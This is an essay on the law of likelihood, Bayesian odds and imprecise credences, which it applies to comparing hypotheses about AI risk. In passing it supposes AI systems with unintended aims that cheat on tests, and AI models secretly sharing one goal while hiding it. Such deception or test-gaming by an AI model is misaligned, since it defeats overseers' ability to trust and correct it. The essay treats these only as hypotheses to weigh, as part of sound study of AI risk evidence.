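# Comparing AI risk hypotheses by likelihood, without absolute credences

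## Three questions about evidence of AI risk

Estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and forecasters have no agreed method for settling who is right. Some researchers decline to give a number. Statisticians and philosophers of science have developed an account of evidence that may suit these researchers. On this account, an observation supports one hypothesis over another if it is more likely under the first than under the second, even when nobody can say how probable either hypothesis is.

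Can someone who thinks nobody can responsibly put a probability on AI catastrophe still say what a new finding supports? In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a report commissioned by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Salvaggio (2026) in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen in one year by as much as would previously have taken two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, though with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. Even without a starting probability of catastrophe to update, this person can say that the finding supports the hypothesis that AI is speeding up AI research, because a doubled pace is surely more likely if that is true than if research is going on much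 as before.

### Bayes' theorem in odds form

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The prior odds of two hypotheses, P(H1)/P(H2), are the ratio of one's credences in them before seeing the evidence. The likelihood of a hypothesis, written P(E|H), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. This differs from the probability of the hypothesis, although everyday English uses "likelihood" for both. For example, if a coin from one's pocket lands heads, the hypothesis that it has two heads has a likelihood of 1, but it is still improbable. The likelihood ratio is P(E|H1) divided by P(E|H2).

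Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising credences, connects these quantities. For a single hypothesis it runs P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E). Write that out once for H1 and once for H2, divide the one by the other, and P(E) cancels:

P(H1|E) / P(H2|E) = [P(E|H1) / P(E|H2)] × [P(H1) / P(H2)]

The posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. P(E) cancels, which is useful because calculating it normally requires knowing how probable the evidence would be if H were false. Titelbaum (2022), in *The Problem of the Priors and Alternatives to Bayesianism*, points out that for a theory like general relativity, it is unclear what to expect if all we know is that the theory is false. The odds form requires only two hypotheses, each definite enough to determine how probable the evidence would be if it were true.

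Tokhadze (2022), in *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief*, gives a medical example. A test for a skin disease comes up positive in 95% of people who have the disease and 5% of people who do not, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.95/0.05 = 19, which is strong evidence for the disease. But if only 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999, the posterior odds are 19 to 9,999, and the patient's probability of being ill is about 0.2%. Among a million people, 95 of the 100 who are ill test positive, but so do nearly 50,000 of the 999,900 who are well. If half of people had the disease, the same result would make illness 95% probable. For a positive test to make illness even 50% probable, 1 person in 20 would need to have the disease.

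The ratio of 19 does not depend on how common the disease is, so two doctors who disagree widely about that can both report it. Because a patient either has the disease or does not, the posterior odds convert directly into a probability. This conversion seldom works for AI, because two hypotheses about AI seldom cover all the possibilities. One can be favored over the other at odds of 19 to 1 while both are very improbable.

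### What to believe and what to do

In 1997 the statistician Richard Royall separated three questions, which Tokhadze sets out: what the present evidence supports, what you should believe given that evidence, and what you should do. The test's error rates are enough to answer the evidence question. Likelihoodists such as Royall answer it with the law of likelihood, the principle that evidence favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. The belief question also requires the prior. The action question also depends on costs and benefits, which can matter more than the prior. A doctor may reasonably prescribe a harmless medicine without knowing quite how rare the disease is, but would want to be nearly certain before prescribing one that injures healthy people.

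In 2008, the philosopher Elliott Sober advised people who have likelihoods but no prior worth defending to "change the subject", that is, to stop asking what to believe and ask what the evidence supports. Sober accepts Bayesian reasoning where priors have empirical backing. In a passage that Titelbaum quotes, Sober says this backing can come from frequency data, such as the incidence of a disease, or from a well-tested theory, such as Mendelian genetics, which gives a child of two Aa parents a one-half chance of being Aa. Einstein's theory of relativity had neither kind of support for its prior. The true theory of gravity was not drawn at random from a set of rivals whose proportions we could estimate.

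Tokhadze objects that most scientific theories lack the priors this advice requires, so a likelihoodist who follows Sober can rarely tell anyone what to believe about them. He argues that likelihoods can sometimes guide belief about which of two hypotheses is more probable. Titelbaum objects from the Bayesian side that a prior not derived wholly from data need not be arbitrary, since it may reflect the accepted practice of a discipline or a considered trade-off between simplicity and strength. Even people who share Sober's worry about priors therefore need not follow his advice, though if they do, they can still compare hypotheses by likelihood.

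### Who declines to give a probability, and why

People who refuse to give a probability of AI catastrophe may be denying that the probability exists, that anyone knows it, or that it should guide policy. People often make these denials together, but the reasons for each are different.

Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is said to be uncertainty to which no probability can properly be assigned. The economist Tyler Cowen comes close to saying that we face it with AI. In a post that Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI* discussed in March 2023, Cowen urged readers to acknowledge "radical uncertainty". Cowen argued that no one foresaw what the printing press would bring when it was introduced, and that existential risk from AI is a distant possibility, like every other future one might imagine. A commenter under Richard Ngo's *Communicating effectively under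 Knightian norms* took the post to be about an optimistic attitude to Knightian uncertainty. Cowen doesn't make clear whether the probability does not exist or whether it exists but no one can foresee it.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) that uncertainty is no reason for calm. Cowen might appeal to the base rate that no major invention has yet killed humanity, but Alexander could answer that more intelligent successor species have repeatedly wiped out their predecessors. Alexander also objected to listing a hundred possible futures and giving extinction 1%, because there is no reason to treat the futures on such a list as equally probable. He put the risk at 33%, and held that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%. But Tokhadze notes that rules like this depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If you spread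 your belief evenly over three theories of quantum gravity and "none of these", each gets a quarter, but once somebody proposes another theory, each gets a fifth. Alexander's objection to the list of futures is much the same. He is right that uncertainty does not imply safety, but this does not make 50% the neutral estimate.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, draws on risk analysis, which defines risk as the product of hazard, exposure, and vulnerability. Benthall objects that "AI" does not name a precise hazard and that nobody has explained which outcomes would be similarly bad to extinction. If so, there is no definite event to assign a probability to.

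The fullest case against numerical probabilities of AI risk comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It concerns whether we can know these probabilities, rather than whether they exist. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) examines the grounds on which a forecaster could convince a sceptic. Insurers use a reference class, a set of similar past events, but there is no useful one for extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have records of thousands of small impacts and physics to connect size with frequency and damage. Nobody has a comparable model of AI. These grounds are close to Sober's two sources of defensible priors, and neither is adequate for AI risk. That leaves forecasters with judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

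Those judgements vary widely. In a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction by AI before 2100. A quarter of them gave 0.25% or less, and a quarter gave 12% or more. The median among forecasters with strong records on other questions was 0.38%. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that counting deaths from AI so far would not help, because any trend fitted to them would describe present systems, not the future ones that people fear.

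Could track records show whom to trust? Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports them exactly. The other never reports less than 1%, and so overstates every danger rarer than that, some by orders of magnitude. Their forecasts differ on only about one event in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a common formula for grading forecasts, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing the better forecaster score higher. In a reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus defends probabilities in policy partly because they let people see who forecasts AI progress accurately. This argument works for events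 that happen often enough to score, but not for a claim that the chance of extinction is 1% rather than one in a million.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using forecasts of AI risk to set public policy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could not reasonably reject, and that a guess is not such a justification. They do not object in principle to giving unique events a probability, or to forecasting AI risk as an academic exercise or to help private companies. One reader commented on the essay that uncertainty is a problem for both sides, because the essay's claim that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk is also a judgement about how probabilities compare.

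They have kept to this position. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they wrote that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations" and recommended policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if their own assumptions proved wrong. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues that society should build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, rather than limit what AI companies may release. It makes this case without using probabilities of catastrophe, on the grounds that limits would be costly and hard to enforce because openly available models trail the best ones by only months.

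A person can accept any of these objections and still face the question of which hypothesis the evidence favors. Someone who thinks that ministers should ignore probabilities of extinction, or that nobody can know them, may still agree that METR's finding was more likely under one hypothesis than under another. Benthall's objection is harder to set aside, because vagueness undermines likelihoods as much as priors. Without a definition of an AI catastrophe, nobody can say how probable a given benchmark result would be if one were coming.

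Narayanan and Kapoor also write that there is little evidence that could change anyone's beliefs about existential risk from AI one way or the other. In other words, almost every finding would have a likelihood ratio near 1. That may be true of extinction but false of narrower hypotheses, and they consider forecasts of AI milestones more achievable and more meaningful. They do argue about what particular findings support, which doesn't require a probability of doom. When readers came round to their view after the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, called the shift strange, since a single product update is weak evidence about the course of AI. When Anthropic published a chart of how far it had automated its own work, Narayanan wrote on Substack that the chart did not imply an approaching intelligence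 explosion, because even if nearly all tasks were automated, people would still have to do the work between them that nobody can specify.

### Two families of hypotheses

Comparisons of this kind need hypotheses narrower than "AI catastrophe", each with a rival that someone could actually hold.

A fast-progress hypothesis holds that AI capabilities are growing, or will grow, faster than a stated rival trend. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes an ambitious version, the "superintelligence perspective", in which AI will automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, the feedback will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability, and these will transform the world very soon afterwards. The rival is the normal-technology hypothesis, which follows Narayanan and Kapoor. In lecture slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan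 writes that AI's transformative effects will unfold "Over decades." On this view, the slow part is largely the spread of AI through workplaces and institutions, so a rapid rise in test scores does not automatically count against it. A fair comparison has to specify how fast the capabilities themselves are growing, for example twice as fast as before or in line with the earlier trend.

A misalignment-prone hypothesis holds that current training methods tend to produce AI systems with aims their developers did not intend. Its rival, the intended-aims hypothesis, holds that these methods mostly produce the aims developers wanted, and that when systems misbehave, the cause is usually a mistake, an unclear instruction or a lack of ability.

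Either family could be right without the other, and misalignment would not necessarily lead to catastrophe. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, disputes the claim that control without alignment is enough to mitigate the risk. Someone who accepts that claim could agree that training often produces misaligned systems and still expect people to control them.

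## The law of likelihood

The law of likelihood has two parts, and a person can accept the first without the second. The first, qualitative part is that evidence E favours hypothesis H1 over hypothesis H2 exactly when P(E|H1) is greater than P(E|H2). The second, quantitative part is that the likelihood ratio, P(E|H1)/P(E|H2), measures how strongly E favours H1 over H2. If the ratio is 1, E favours neither.

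Royall illustrated the law with a trial of a new medical treatment, which the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo works through in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2018). The old treatment succeeds in about 20% of patients, and researchers hope the new one succeeds in 80%. In the trial, the new treatment succeeds in 9 of 17 patients. If each patient independently has a chance θ of success, the probability of that exact sequence of results is θ⁹ × (1 − θ)⁸. The likelihood ratio for 80% against 20% is therefore (0.8/0.2)⁹ × (0.2/0.8)⁸ = 4, so the results favour 80%. But they favour 50% over 80% by a ratio of 22, and 50% over 20% by 89. Anyone who looked only at the ratio of 4 might think the treatment works in most patients, even though 80% and 20% both fit the data badly.

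Only the ratio of the likelihoods matters, not their size. Even if θ is 50%, the chance of getting that exact run of 17 results is about 8 in a million, but this doesn't count against the hypothesis, because the run is even less probable under its rivals.

A finding can also favour one hypothesis over another without being good evidence for either. *QUOL Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism*, a paper on what makes a standard of evidence objective, describes someone who finds a whitish metal object near a tin mine and sees that it burns bluish-white. Cerium burns blue and cadmium burns red, so the colour favours cerium over cadmium. But tin burns bluish-white, and the object is probably tin.

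### From Hacking to Sober

The idea goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher, but the philosopher Ian Hacking named the law in 1965, in *Logic of Statistical Inference*. In 1972 the geneticist and statistician Anthony Edwards published a stronger version, the "Likelihood Axiom", which holds that, within a statistical model, the likelihood ratio contains all the information the data provide about the relative merits of two hypotheses. *How pseudo-hypotheses defeat a non-Bayesian theory of evidence* (Howson, 2016) quotes the axiom in full.

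If the likelihood ratio captures all the evidence that data provide about two hypotheses, then experiments with different plans for when to stop can provide the same evidence. Suppose one researcher decides to toss a coin ten times and gets two heads. Another decides to toss until the second head appears, which happens on the tenth toss. If θ is the coin's chance of landing heads, the first result has probability 45 × θ²(1 − θ)⁸ and the second has probability 9 × θ²(1 − θ)⁸. The 45 and the 9 cancel when we compare two values of θ, so the two researchers have the same evidence about the coin. Classical statisticians disagree because their significance tests also take account of results that could have occurred but did not, which depend on when the researcher planned to stop.

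Royall turned the law into a working method in *Statistical Evidence* (1997). He also held that observations are evidence only about one hypothesis relative to another. Sober, who uses Bayes' theorem where he can, made a more modest claim for the law and applied it to evolutionary biology.

For a Bayesian, the law follows from the odds form of Bayes' theorem, because evidence changes the odds only through the likelihood ratio. Likelihoodists don't use priors, so they cannot derive the law this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, they have to adopt it as an axiom, and they apply it only where the likelihoods have definite, objective values. This usually limits the law to simple hypotheses, such as "the chance of heads is exactly 0.65", and excludes composite ones, such as "the chance of heads is above 0.65".

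### Royall's benchmarks and the bound on misleading evidence

Royall proposed that a likelihood ratio of 8 counts as fairly strong evidence and a ratio of 32 as strong evidence. He illustrated these values with an urn that holds either only white balls or equal numbers of white and black. You draw a ball, note its colour, put it back and draw again. Each white ball is twice as probable if the urn is all white, so three white balls in a row give a ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and five in a row give 32. A ratio of 8 in a medical trial therefore favours one hypothesis over the other as strongly as three white balls in a row favour the all-white urn.

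In a comment on Mayo's blog post *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)*, John Byrd asked how Royall could justify such cut-offs while ignoring how often they would mislead researchers. Mayo replied that Royall seemed to have chosen them intuitively. The choice of 8 over 7 or 10 is a convention, but it can be proved in a few lines that there is a mathematical limit on how often such ratios mislead.

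Suppose that H2 is true, and call a result misleading if it favours H1 by a ratio of k or more. For every misleading result x, P(x|H1) is at least k times P(x|H2), which means that P(x|H2) is at most P(x|H1)/k. Add this up over all the misleading results:

P(misleading result | H2) ≤ P(misleading result | H1) / k ≤ 1/k

The last step holds because no probability exceeds 1. So if H2 is true, the chance of getting a ratio of 8 or more in favour of H1 is at most 1/8, or 12.5%, and the chance of getting 32 or more is at most 1/32, or about 3.1%. The urn example reaches the limit exactly, because if half the balls are white, the chance of drawing three white balls in a row is 1/8. In many problems the chance is much lower. When the data follow a bell curve of known width and the two hypotheses differ about its centre, the chance is never more than about 2.1% for a ratio of 8 or more, or about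 0.4% for 32 or more.

The bound holds even if a researcher checks the ratio after every observation and stops as soon as it reaches k. With the half-white urn, a single black ball permanently rules out the all-white hypothesis, so the chance of ever reaching 8 is 1/8, however long the researcher is willing to continue. The bound does require the researcher to fix both hypotheses before seeing the data.

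### Public likelihoods and private priors

Likelihoodists often say that likelihoods are public while priors are private. Titelbaum (2024) explains the difference. Sometimes a hypothesis entails the result of an experiment, which makes the likelihood 1. More often it gives the result some intermediate chance, and a rule called the Principal Principle requires our credence in the result, supposing the hypothesis is true, to equal that chance. Either way, the content of the hypothesis settles the likelihood but not how probable the hypothesis was to begin with. Likelihoodists therefore want scientists to publish likelihoods and let readers combine them with their own priors.

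One of Sober's examples is the genetic code, which cells use to translate triplets of DNA letters into amino acids. Almost all living things use the same code, and the few exceptions use very similar ones. We should expect this if all life descends from a common ancestor, because organisms inherit their code and most changes to it would be disastrous. If different groups arose separately, they could easily have different codes, since many others would apparently have worked. The shared code therefore favours common ancestry over separate origins.

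Nobody has a sample of inhabited planets from which to work out the prior probability that all life on Earth has a common ancestor, but biologists can investigate the likelihoods. If chemists found that only one genetic code was feasible, organisms that arose separately would share it too, and the likelihood ratio of common to separate ancestry would fall towards 1. Two biologists with quite different hunches about the origin of life could both accept that argument.

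However, the contrast between public and private is less sharp than likelihoodists suggest. *QUOL* distinguishes statistical hypotheses, which fix the probabilities of the data by themselves, from scientific hypotheses, which do so only with further assumptions. "This coin lands heads half the time, and each toss is independent" is a statistical hypothesis. "This coin is evenly weighted" is a scientific one, because the probability of heads also depends on how the coin is tossed, and a machine could be built to throw heads. Scientists mostly test scientific hypotheses. When they agree about the likelihoods, it is often because they share background beliefs, and in those cases the likelihoods are widely shared credences.

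The paper nevertheless proves that the law is objective in one sense. The proof concerns Bayesians who agree on the likelihoods for two incompatible simple hypotheses, H1 and H2, but who may have any priors that rule out neither. E favours H1 over H2 by the law exactly when every one of these Bayesians, assuming that one of the two hypotheses is true, would become more confident of H1 on learning E. A person without a prior can therefore report a conclusion that everyone with a prior would accept, provided that they all accept the likelihoods.

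The law of likelihood requires each hypothesis to give the evidence a probability, which is a hard requirement to meet for hypotheses about AI. For example, the hypothesis that present training methods tend to produce systems with unintended aims does not specify how often such a system would cheat on a test. People have to estimate this from their beliefs about how models work, and those beliefs differ.

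### Demons and trick decks

The best-known objection to the law is that it lets evidence strongly favour absurd hypotheses. When you draw the six of spades from a shuffled deck, the probability of that card was 1/52 if the draw was fair, but 1 if a powerful demon wanted you to draw it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 52 in favour of the demon hypothesis, well above Royall's benchmark for strong evidence.

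In Howson's more extreme version, someone tosses a fair-looking coin 100 times, writes down the results, and considers the hypothesis that Santa willed exactly that sequence. The likelihood ratio favours this hypothesis over the hypothesis that the coin is fair by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

Royall accepted consequences of this kind. In his example, you turn over the top card of an ordinary-looking deck and find the ace of diamonds. This favours the hypothesis that all 52 cards are aces of diamonds over the hypothesis that the deck is normal, again by a ratio of 52. Royall thought that people who find this disturbing are confusing evidence with belief. You are right not to believe in the trick deck, because you had good reason to think it very improbable beforehand. But if you had already been wondering about that particular trick deck, you should have taken the ace of diamonds as strong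 evidence for it over a normal deck.

Howson finds this reply unsatisfying. If the evidence for one theory is stronger than for another, we ought to find the first more believable, other things being equal, yet nobody finds Santa any more believable after the coin tosses. A Bayesian can explain this by giving Santa a prior of effectively zero, but a likelihoodist has no priors to use.

Part of the trouble comes from comparing a very specific demon with a general hypothesis about fair draws. Before the draw, you had no reason to think that a demon would prefer the six of spades to any other card. If the hypothesis is only that a demon wanted you to draw some particular card, and you treat the 52 possible preferences as equally probable, then the six of spades has a probability of 1/52, the same as in a fair draw, and the likelihood ratio is 1. The factor of 52 that the specific hypothesis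 gains from the card only offsets the improbability of guessing the demon's preference in advance. The same applies to trick decks and to Santa's 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. This seems to be the best answer to the objection, but a strict likelihoodist cannot give it, because it requires assigning weights to the demon's possible preferences.

### Hypotheses fitted after the fact

Mayo objects to how people arrive at their hypotheses, and her objection would apply even if none of the hypotheses were absurd. As the statistician George Barnard pointed out to Hacking, there is always a rival hypothesis that fits the data perfectly, namely that "things just had to turn out the way they actually did". The law does not require anyone to name the rival in advance. If the deck is normal, whichever card you turn over will favour a trick deck made up entirely of that card by 52 to 1, so the chance of finding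 strong evidence against the truth is 100%.

This doesn't contradict the 1/k bound. If you name the ace-of-diamonds deck before drawing from a normal deck, your chance of being misled is only 1 in 52, exactly what the bound allows. If you choose among the 52 trick decks after seeing the card, that chance is 1, the sum of the chances for each deck.

Royall again replied that prior beliefs would deal with the problem. In *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt*, Mayo disagrees for two reasons. A hypothesis that someone built to fit the data may be plausible, so a low prior would be wrong, but those data still support it less than if the person had predicted them. Relying on priors also leaves biased reasoning to be caught by the reasoner, who is "the one in danger of confirmation bias". Mayo compares the law to a Texan who fires at the side of a barn, paints a target around the holes and claims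 to be a marksman. On Mayo's own account, data support a hypothesis only if the test had a good chance of showing that the hypothesis was false if it was.

Michael Lew, commenting on that post, defended the law by citing Edwards's phrase "within the framework of a statistical model". Lew argued that likelihoods are comparable only within one model, and that a model in which the coin has a fixed chance of heads excludes the hypothesis that this exact sequence had to happen. Another commenter asked what stops us from enlarging the model until it includes both. Lew answered that once the model includes the sure-thing hypothesis, nothing is left to compare it with. But Royall compared trick decks with normal ones without difficulty, so this answer probably doesn't cover every case. Greg Gandenberger, a philosopher who also commented, kept the law as an account of evidence but concluded that we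 cannot decide what to commit ourselves to from likelihoods alone.

Mayo seems right that the history of a hypothesis matters, including for hypotheses about AI. Someone who reads METR's report on Anthropic, and only then proposes that AI research is now running at exactly double speed, has fitted the hypothesis to the data. The 1/k bound does not protect against this, but it would if they wrote the hypothesis down and then compared it with its rival on next year's scores. Likelihoodists can take this step, though the law of likelihood does not require it.

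### Hacking's tanks

Hacking himself gave up the law. Reviewing Edwards's book in 1972, he described an army that captures an enemy tank with the serial number 2176, knowing that the numbers start at 1. If the enemy made N tanks, and N is at least 2176, the probability of capturing that one is 1/N. Under the law, the best-supported answer is therefore that N is exactly 2176, but it would be a remarkable coincidence to capture the very last tank.

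A likelihoodist can reply that the evidence favours 2176 over nearby totals only weakly. The ratio for 2176 against 3000 is 3000/2176, or about 1.4, and it doesn't reach Royall's benchmark of 8 until the alternative total is 17,408. Since the law only compares two totals, it doesn't imply that the army should expect 2176.

Hacking foresaw this reply and said that his worry went deeper. In a measurement problem whose errors follow a bell curve, two hypotheses can have the same likelihood ratio as 2176 and 3000 tanks, but Hacking had no inclination to say that the evidence was equally strong in both problems. This threatens only the quantitative part of the law, because even if a ratio of 1.4 means different things in different problems, a ratio above 1 could still show which hypothesis the evidence favours. A Bayesian can also answer that a ratio of 1.4 multiplies the prior odds by 1.4 in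 any problem. Someone without priors can only fall back on the 1/k bound, which holds in every problem but gives little reassurance here, since it is about 73% for a ratio of 1.4. By 1980 Hacking denied that there was any such thing as a logic of statistical inference.

### Fitelson's card and the weak law

The philosopher Branden Fitelson (2007) gave a counterexample to the law. Someone draws a card at random from an ordinary deck and tells you that it is a spade. One hypothesis is that the card is the ace of spades, and another is that it is black. The probability that it is a spade is 1 if it is the ace of spades, but only 1/2 if it is black. So the law implies that the evidence favours "ace of spades" over "black" by a ratio of 2. Yet learning that the card is a spade proves that it is black, and leaves only a 1 in 13 chance that it is the ace.

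Much of the puzzle remains even if the hypotheses are made incompatible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the law only for incompatible hypotheses, which would exclude the original case because the ace of spades is black. We can, however, change "black" to "black, but not the ace of spades". Of those 25 cards, 12 are spades, so the likelihood is 12/25 and the law still favours the ace. Yet learning that the card is a spade raises the probability of the ace only from 2% to 8%, while the probability of some other black card rises from 48% to 92%.

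The law is right in one sense, because the odds of the ace against the other black cards have improved from 1:25 to 1:12. But the other black cards have gained far more against everything else, because all the red cards are gone. According to Fitelson, the problem is that the law leaves out the likelihood of each hypothesis's catch-all, which is the hypothesis that it is false. If the card is not the ace of spades, the probability of a spade is 12/51. If it is not black, the probability is 0. "Black" therefore does infinitely better than its catch-all, while "ace of spades" does only 4.25 times better.

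Bayesians do not all agree about this case. Those who measure support by how many times a hypothesis's probability has multiplied will side with the law, because the ace has gone up fourfold and "black" only twofold. Those who subtract the old probability from the new one will side with "black", which has gained 50 percentage points against the ace's 6. What Fitelson thought all Bayesian accounts had in common was a weaker principle, the weak law of likelihood:

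E favours H1 over H2 if P(E|H1) > P(E|H2) and P(E|not-H1) ≤ P(E|not-H2).

Under the weak law, evidence favours H1 over H2 if H1 makes the evidence more probable than H2 does, and the falsity of H1 makes it no more probable than the falsity of H2 does. The spade fails the second condition, since 12/51 is greater than 0, so the weak law does not imply that it favours the ace. Festa and Cevolani, in *Unfolding the Grammar of Bayesian Confirmation*, constructed a Bayesian measure of support that violates even the weak law, though they describe the principles that such measures obey as strange at first sight.

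Unfortunately the second condition brings priors back. As Howson notes, the likelihood of a catch-all is an average over all the ways a hypothesis could be false, weighted by how probable each of them is:

P(E|not-H) = [P(E|A) × P(A) + P(E|B) × P(B) + ...] / P(not-H)

where A, B and so on are the alternatives to H. For a deck of cards we can do the sum. For a hypothesis about AI we would need a prior for every alternative, including those that nobody has thought of.

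Sometimes we can check the condition without doing the sum. If H1 and H2 are incompatible and between them cover every possibility, each is the other's catch-all, and the condition holds whenever H1 has the higher likelihood. If other possibilities remain, it is enough that they make the evidence no more probable than H1 does and no less probable than H2 does. The catch-all for H1 then averages H2 with the others, and the catch-all for H2 averages H1 with the others, so the first average cannot be higher than the second. But if the test questions had leaked into the training data, the doubled pace METR found might be more probable than on either "AI is speeding up AI research" or "research is going on as before". The evidence would still favour the first of these hypotheses over the second under the law, but we could no longer be sure that it did under the weak law. A sensible reader would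 want to rule out leaked questions before relying heavily on the comparison.

### Sober's restriction

Sober responded to Fitelson's card example by limiting the law to cases where the probabilities of the hypotheses are not available. Pfeifer discusses this response in *Evidence and Evolution*, a review of Sober's 2008 book of that name. The response makes likelihoodism a fallback for people who cannot be Bayesians. We don't need the law for the card, because we know what is in the deck and can work out that the card is certainly black and probably not the ace. We may use it for common ancestry, whose prior probability we do not know.

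Someone who has no credence about AI can still use the law of likelihood, even if they agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that nobody has adequate grounds for such a number. But without a prior, they lose the usual defence against demons. Royall could tell people troubled by the trick deck that they disbelieved in it because their prior for it was low. Someone with no prior for a hypothesis cannot say that. Suppose a critic proposes that every AI model secretly shares one goal and behaves exactly as it has in order to hide it. This hypothesis fits all the evidence perfectly, and the law gives someone with no view of its probability no reason to dismiss it. In practice, such people do think the story far-fetched, even if they would not put a number on it. They can also insist, with Mayo, that the critic name the hypothesis before the next observation. Both responses rely on something besides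 likelihoods.

A lack of priors can also leave us without likelihoods. In Fitelson's example, the likelihood of "black" is 1/2 only because the deck has as many clubs as spades, and the same fact about the deck supplies the priors. If we did not know what was in the deck, we would lose both. Similarly, "AI is speeding up AI research" could mean a gain of 5% or of 500%, and METR's finding is far more probable on some of these gains than on others, so the likelihood of the hypothesis depends on how probable each gain is. Someone with no credence about AI can use the law most safely when two people have each committed to a definite forecast with a stated margin of error, such as scores rising at last year's pace or at twice that pace. We can then calculate the likelihoods from the forecasts and see which did better without a prior.

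## Favouring when credences are undefined

Someone who refuses to give a probability for a hypothesis about AI still has beliefs about it, and evidence should affect those beliefs. Philosophers often represent such a person's beliefs with a credal set, a set of probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee, in which each function is a member with a definite credence in every proposition. The person counts as more confident of rain than of snow only if every member is. If the members disagree, the person has no settled view about which is more likely.

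When evidence arrives, the person updates each member by Bayes' theorem, and the updated members make up the new credal set. If the person has no idea whether a hypothesis is true, the credal set is vacuous, meaning that for any probability between 0 and 1, some member gives the hypothesis that probability. Vacuous sets have belief inertia, which means that updating leaves their range of probabilities unchanged.

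### The members move but the range does not

Suppose that H1 and H2 are the only possibilities, and that the evidence has a probability of 0.9 if H1 is true and 0.1 if H2 is true. The likelihood ratio is 9, so if a member of the set gave H1 a probability of p, it now gives 9p/(1 + 8p). A credence of 0.01 becomes about 0.083, 0.5 becomes 0.9, and 0.9 becomes about 0.988. Every member's credence in H1 has risen, but the set still covers everything between 0 and 1, as it did before the evidence. The member now at 0.5 started at 0.1, and the one now at 0.01 started at about 0.001. Ten independent findings of the same strength would multiply every member's odds on H1 by about 3.5 billion without changing the range.

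In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (2013), Rinard objects that people with vacuous credal sets sometimes cannot learn from experience. *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences* (Moss 2020) quotes Rinard's example of an urn in which either all the marbles are green or exactly one in ten is. Each green marble drawn and replaced is ten times as probable if all the marbles are green as it is if one in ten is. After 20 green marbles in a row, the likelihood ratio is 10²⁰, and almost anyone would be sure that the urn is all green, but someone who began with a vacuous credal set must still say that the probability of its being all green could be anything.

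Yet this person can say a good deal about what the marbles show. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* (2018), suggests that evidence determinately favours a hypothesis, for someone with a credal set, if it makes the hypothesis more probable on every member of the set. The green marbles do this. The strength of the evidence is also the same on every member, since the odds are always multiplied by 10²⁰, and the members differ only in their starting odds.

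With more than two hypotheses, the members still agree about how the odds change, and so about which of two hypotheses the evidence favours, but they may disagree about whether H1 has become more probable. Suppose, for illustration, that the doubled pace METR found had a probability of 0.2 if AI is speeding up AI research (H1), 0.1 if research is going on as before (H2), and 0.8 if the test questions had leaked. Every member then doubles the odds of H1 against H2. But a member who began with a credence of one third in each hypothesis becomes less confident in H1, going from 0.33 to 0.18, because the leak becomes much more probable. A member who began with only 0.05 on the leak, and split the rest equally between H1 and H2, becomes more confident in H1, going from 0.475 to 0.52.

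Members that start at exactly 0 or 1 never move, because odds of zero multiplied by 9 are still zero. Peden's *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes an alien coin whose shape is so unfamiliar that, for all you know, it always lands on the same side. If your beliefs may not go beyond your evidence, you seem to have to include members that give one side a probability of 1. Only evidence that entails or contradicts a hypothesis will remove members that give it a probability of 0 or 1. With such members in the set, we can say at most that some members move towards H1 and none moves away.

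### Robust Bayesianism

Mayo-Wilson and Saraf (2020), in *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism*, define evidence by this kind of agreement. In their view, robust Bayesianism, evidence for a hypothesis is whatever makes everyone with permissible beliefs more confident of it. E strictly favours H1 over H2 if, supposing that one of them is true, E would raise somebody's confidence in H1 and lower nobody's. The definition doesn't require everyone's confidence to rise, because some people may already be certain.

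Which beliefs are permissible depends on the setting. A court, for example, may require jurors to start out confident that the defendant is innocent. If every prior is permissible and the hypotheses are simple, robust Bayesianism agrees with the law of likelihood about the strength of evidence as well as its direction. In that case, one observation supports H1 over H2 more than another does on every prior exactly when its likelihood ratio is higher. *Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* gives the example of a coin, where fifty heads in 100 tosses are better evidence of fairness than five heads in ten. If the rival hypothesis is that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the likelihood ratios are about 7.7 and 1.2, so everyone who is not already certain should shift further towards believing the coin is fair after the longer run.

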